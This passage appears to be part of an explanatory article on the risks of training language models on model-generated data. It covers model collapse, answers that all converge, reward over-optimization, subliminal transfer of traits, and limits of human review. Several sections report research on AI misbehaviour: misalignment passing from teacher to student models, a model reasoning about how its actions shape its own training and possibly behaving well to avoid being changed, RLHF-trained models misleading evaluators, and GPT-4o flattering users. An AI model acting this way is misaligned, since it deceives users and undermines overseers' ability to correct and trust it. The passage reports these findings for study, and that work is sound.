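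Other recent work sounds far more alarming. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse and that recovery is then nearly impossible. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% can halt improvement. But halting improvement is different from causing decline. Suppose someone estimates an average, and 0.1% of the measurements are one unit too high. This biases the estimate by about 0.001, however many measurements there are. With 10,000 measurements that have a standard deviation of 1, chance error is about 0.01, which is large enough to hide the bias. With 100 million, chance error falls to about 0.0001, and the bias makes up nearly all of the error. A tiny share of bad data can therefore stop progress in theory without making a visible difference to most projects.

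Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions and assumptions. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe worked on both the 0.1% proof and *Beyond Model Collapse*, so the two don't come from opposing groups of researchers. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) studies training on wholly synthetic data as the number of generations goes to infinity, a setup no developer uses.

The most relevant theory for RLHF is probably *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), since it includes a filter. Filtering brings gains in the short term, but in the long run the model converges to what the verifier knows, including its biases. For example, suppose the best length for career advice is 200 words, the reward model prefers 300, the first checkpoint writes 100, and each round closes half the remaining gap to the reward model's preference. The lengths would be 200, 250,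 275 and 288 words. The first round fixes the problem and every later round makes the answers worse, though the reward model's score goes up each time. (The numbers are invented, and the theory deals with much simpler models than chatbots.)

So Lambert seems right that a team that filters its data won't end up with gibberish. But his conditions take work to meet, and a strong filter replaces the risk of collapse with the risk that the filter's errors accumulate.

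The best warning sign of collapse is rising perplexity on a fixed set of human-written text kept out of training. Separate tests of rare skills also help detect it, and adding good samples from earlier rounds to the training data can restore what is missing.

### Answers that are all alike

A model can pass all those tests and still give everyone the same answer. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers described time as either a river or a weaver. Both are good metaphors, so a judge who reads one answer at a time would have no reason to mark either down.

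They measured this on a wider set of open-ended requests by turning each answer into an embedding and averaging the similarity over all pairs:

$$S = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of answer $i$ and $K$ is the number of answers. A model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 for 79% of prompts, even with settings meant to encourage variety. Answers from *different* models were also very similar, at 0.71 to 0.82 on average. Some of this similarity is unavoidable, since any two lists of career ideas will have a lot in common. A team should therefore compare the figure with the similarity of answers by different people to the same prompt.

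Rejection sampling can cause this sameness quickly because it uses only the order of the scores. Suppose 60% of a model's answers to the career prompt begin with talking to a manager, 40% begin with something else, and the reward model always scores the manager answers slightly higher. If the best of five answers is kept, it will be a non-manager answer only when all five are, which happens $0.4^5$, or about 1%, of the time. One round therefore turns a 60–40 split into 99–1, however small the preference.

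Similarity between models is harder to explain. Models learn from overlapping web pages and, increasingly, from one another. For example, NVIDIA used answers from GLM-5 and DeepSeek models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that there is little research on the long-term effects of training models on each other's outputs. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that a variety of models helps slow the narrowing of ideas. That supports Lambert's advice to use diverse teachers, but three teachers may add very little if they all give similar answers.

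When the model's answers become more alike, the next round also improves it less. The best of 30 answers is expected to score about two standard deviations above the mean, so if the standard deviation halves, the gain from picking the best answer halves too. A shrinking spread of scores among each prompt's samples is an early warning, and the team can check for it using scores it has already calculated.

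The simplest way to preserve variety is to keep several good answers that differ from one another instead of only the top one. Human writing also helps, which is one reason the GLM-5 team still uses it. Raising the temperature restores some variety, but raising it too far makes the answers incoherent. Lost variety matters little for arithmetic, where users don't mind all getting the same answer.

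### Chasing the reward model's score

An answer can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model has overrated it. The harder a team selects for high scores, the more overrated answers it picks, and eventually the score rises while quality falls. This is called reward over-optimization.

In OpenAI's 2020 project on summarizing Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues optimized models against a reward model to different degrees and had people judge the summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people's ratings fell short of the reward model's predictions. At the highest levels of optimization, ratings fell as predicted scores rose, and people rated the summaries with the best predicted scores among the worst.

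Human ratings are too expensive for mapping the whole curve, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large reward model for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated its scores as the truth, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimized against the smaller ones. For best-of-$K$ selection, true quality followed

$$Q = \alpha d - \beta d^2, \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

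where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the divergence from the original model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Quality rises at first, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and then falls. Larger reward models trained on more comparisons put off the fall.

Repeated rounds make this more serious than it looks. Suppose a team picks the best of 30 answers, and the new checkpoint learns to write answers like those every time. Picking the best of 30 again, with the same reward model, is then like picking the best of 900 from the original model. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ (invented values), the rounds would go like this:

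| Rounds | Same as the best of | Reward model's score, in standard deviations | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 2.0 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 900 | 3.2 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 27,000 | 4.1 | 1.19 |
| 6 | 729 million | 6.0 | 0.52 |

No real checkpoint learns that perfectly, so actual rounds would move more slowly. But a team that looked only at the third column would think every round had succeeded, even though the model had been getting worse since the second round.

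The main remedy is to collect new comparisons on the latest model's answers and retrain the reward model before each round, as Meta did for Llama 2. The scores from Llama 2's main reward model and a second, independent one never diverged, and Meta's team thought the frequent updates might be the reason. Checking against a second reward model takes little effort, but it would miss a fault that both models share, such as scoring long answers too highly. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning seems to be a fairly weak defence. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, it had much the same effect as stopping training early and didn't lead to better answers at a given distance from the original model.

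A reward signal from real users can go wrong in the same way. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in tests and in a trial with a small group of users. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

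The clearest sign of over-optimization is that the reward score keeps rising while people's preference for new checkpoints stops increasing. Teams should have people compare checkpoints on a few hundred prompts in every round, with the reward model's scores hidden. Checks run by a program avoid a reward model's mistakes about what people prefer, but agents can exploit those checks too.

### Traits that come with the teacher

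Some faults are present in the teacher model from the start, and a filter with the same faults won't catch them. For example, if the generator and the judge both treat a false claim about tax as true, generating more samples or using a stricter threshold won't remove it.

A model can also inherit traits from another model's data when the data has no visible fault. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues used a system prompt to make GPT-4.1 nano love owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy said owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training.

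Misalignment also passed from teacher to student, as the preference for owls had. The team made a teacher misaligned by fine-tuning it on insecure code, had it write lists of numbers, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to ordinary open-ended questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with under 1% for students of normal teachers. Training on correct worked solutions to mathematics problems also passed on misalignment, and these solutions are much closer to real instruction data than lists of numbers are.

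The trait generally didn't pass between models with different starting weights. The mathematics suggests why. Let the teacher's weights be $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\theta_0$ is the shared starting point and $\Delta$ is a small change that includes the love of owls. On any input, the change shifts the model's output by roughly $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of slopes of the output with respect to the weights. A student at $\theta_0$ that takes one small step towards the teacher's output changes its weights by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

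$$\Delta \cdot \eta J^\top J \Delta = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

so imitating the teacher on *any* text, even lists of numbers, never moves the student away from the teacher's overall change and usually moves it closer. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, and the argument no longer applies.

This is awkward for developers because on-policy distillation works best when the specialist teachers start from the student's own checkpoint, which is also the condition for subliminal learning. Subliminal learning may help explain why merging specialists works so well, but it could also pass their unwanted traits to the student.

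Later work suggests the effect is real but fragile. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) reproduced it in open models and traced it to a small number of tokens where teachers with different biases would have written different things. Leaving these tokens out of the training loss mostly removed the effect, and paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. The original experiments used narrow data from a teacher with one exaggerated trait. A million varied answers from an ordinary teacher might pass on much less, or several weak traits that nobody thinks to test for.

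Reading the training data won't reveal this problem. When Cloud and colleagues had models classify the data, the models couldn't reliably find the trait. A team has to test the teacher's behaviour before it generates data, then run the same tests on the student. If a trait shows up in both, the team can regenerate the data with a teacher from another model family, though the student may learn less from the new data.

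A teacher might also come to influence its successors on purpose. In October 2026, Højmark and Newman of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that Z.ai's model occasionally reasons about its own training. It considers that its outputs might be used for SFT or reinforcement learning, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. Sometimes it takes this into account when deciding what to do. The researchers weren't trying to provoke this reasoning, and the test environments didn't mention training or future models.

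In the published examples, GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that the same reasoning could lead a model to protect bad goals by behaving well in training so that training doesn't change it. The finding shows that a current model can think this way, though "occasionally" doesn't establish how often. It is far from showing that a model has slipped something into its successor's data.

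Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning. OpenAI has described such reasoning in its own models. In some scenarios, the reasoning became so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training. The reasoning can also be mistaken. For example, a model might correctly recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that it will be rewarded for following every instruction.

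Developers can respond by searching the reasoning in training transcripts for this pattern in every round, rather than only in the finished model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help developers find what produces the pattern.

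### What people can still catch

Most of these remedies depend on people at some point, but the process began because models were writing better answers than the annotators. Annotators can often still pick the better of two answers, but they can't do so reliably when a wrong answer looks just like a right one.

Training can make that problem worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), with evaluators who had a few minutes to judge each answer. After RLHF, the evaluators approved more of the model's answers, but the model wasn't correct more often. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems. The model had become better at convincing people, which is reward over-optimization with a person in place of the reward model.

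One response is to give the checkers better tools. In OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues trained a model to point out errors in code. It caught more bugs than paid reviewers did, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic raised fewer false alarms than the critic alone. The annotators behind the Skywork reward models also improved when they could search for facts and have code run. But because the critic is also a model, it may miss errors that it shares with the model whose work it checks.

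Another reply is to measure how much the checkers miss. Suppose two reviewers independently read the same 1,000 answers. One finds 30 errors, the other finds 20, and 12 of the errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first one's 30, or 40%, so the 20 errors on the second list are probably about 40% of the total:

$$\frac{30 \times 20}{12} = 50$$

Together they found 38, so about 12 are still in the data. The true number is probably higher, because an error that is hard for one reviewer to find is usually hard for the other. A team can test for this by planting errors of known difficulty among the answers and counting how many the reviewers find.

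People are also good at noticing some problems even when the model does the task better than they do. Anyone can see that 50 metaphors are all about rivers, or that an adviser agrees with everything the user says, if they see 50 answers side by side instead of one pair at a time. In 2025, some testers thought GPT-4o felt slightly off, and they didn't need to write better answers than GPT-4o to notice it.
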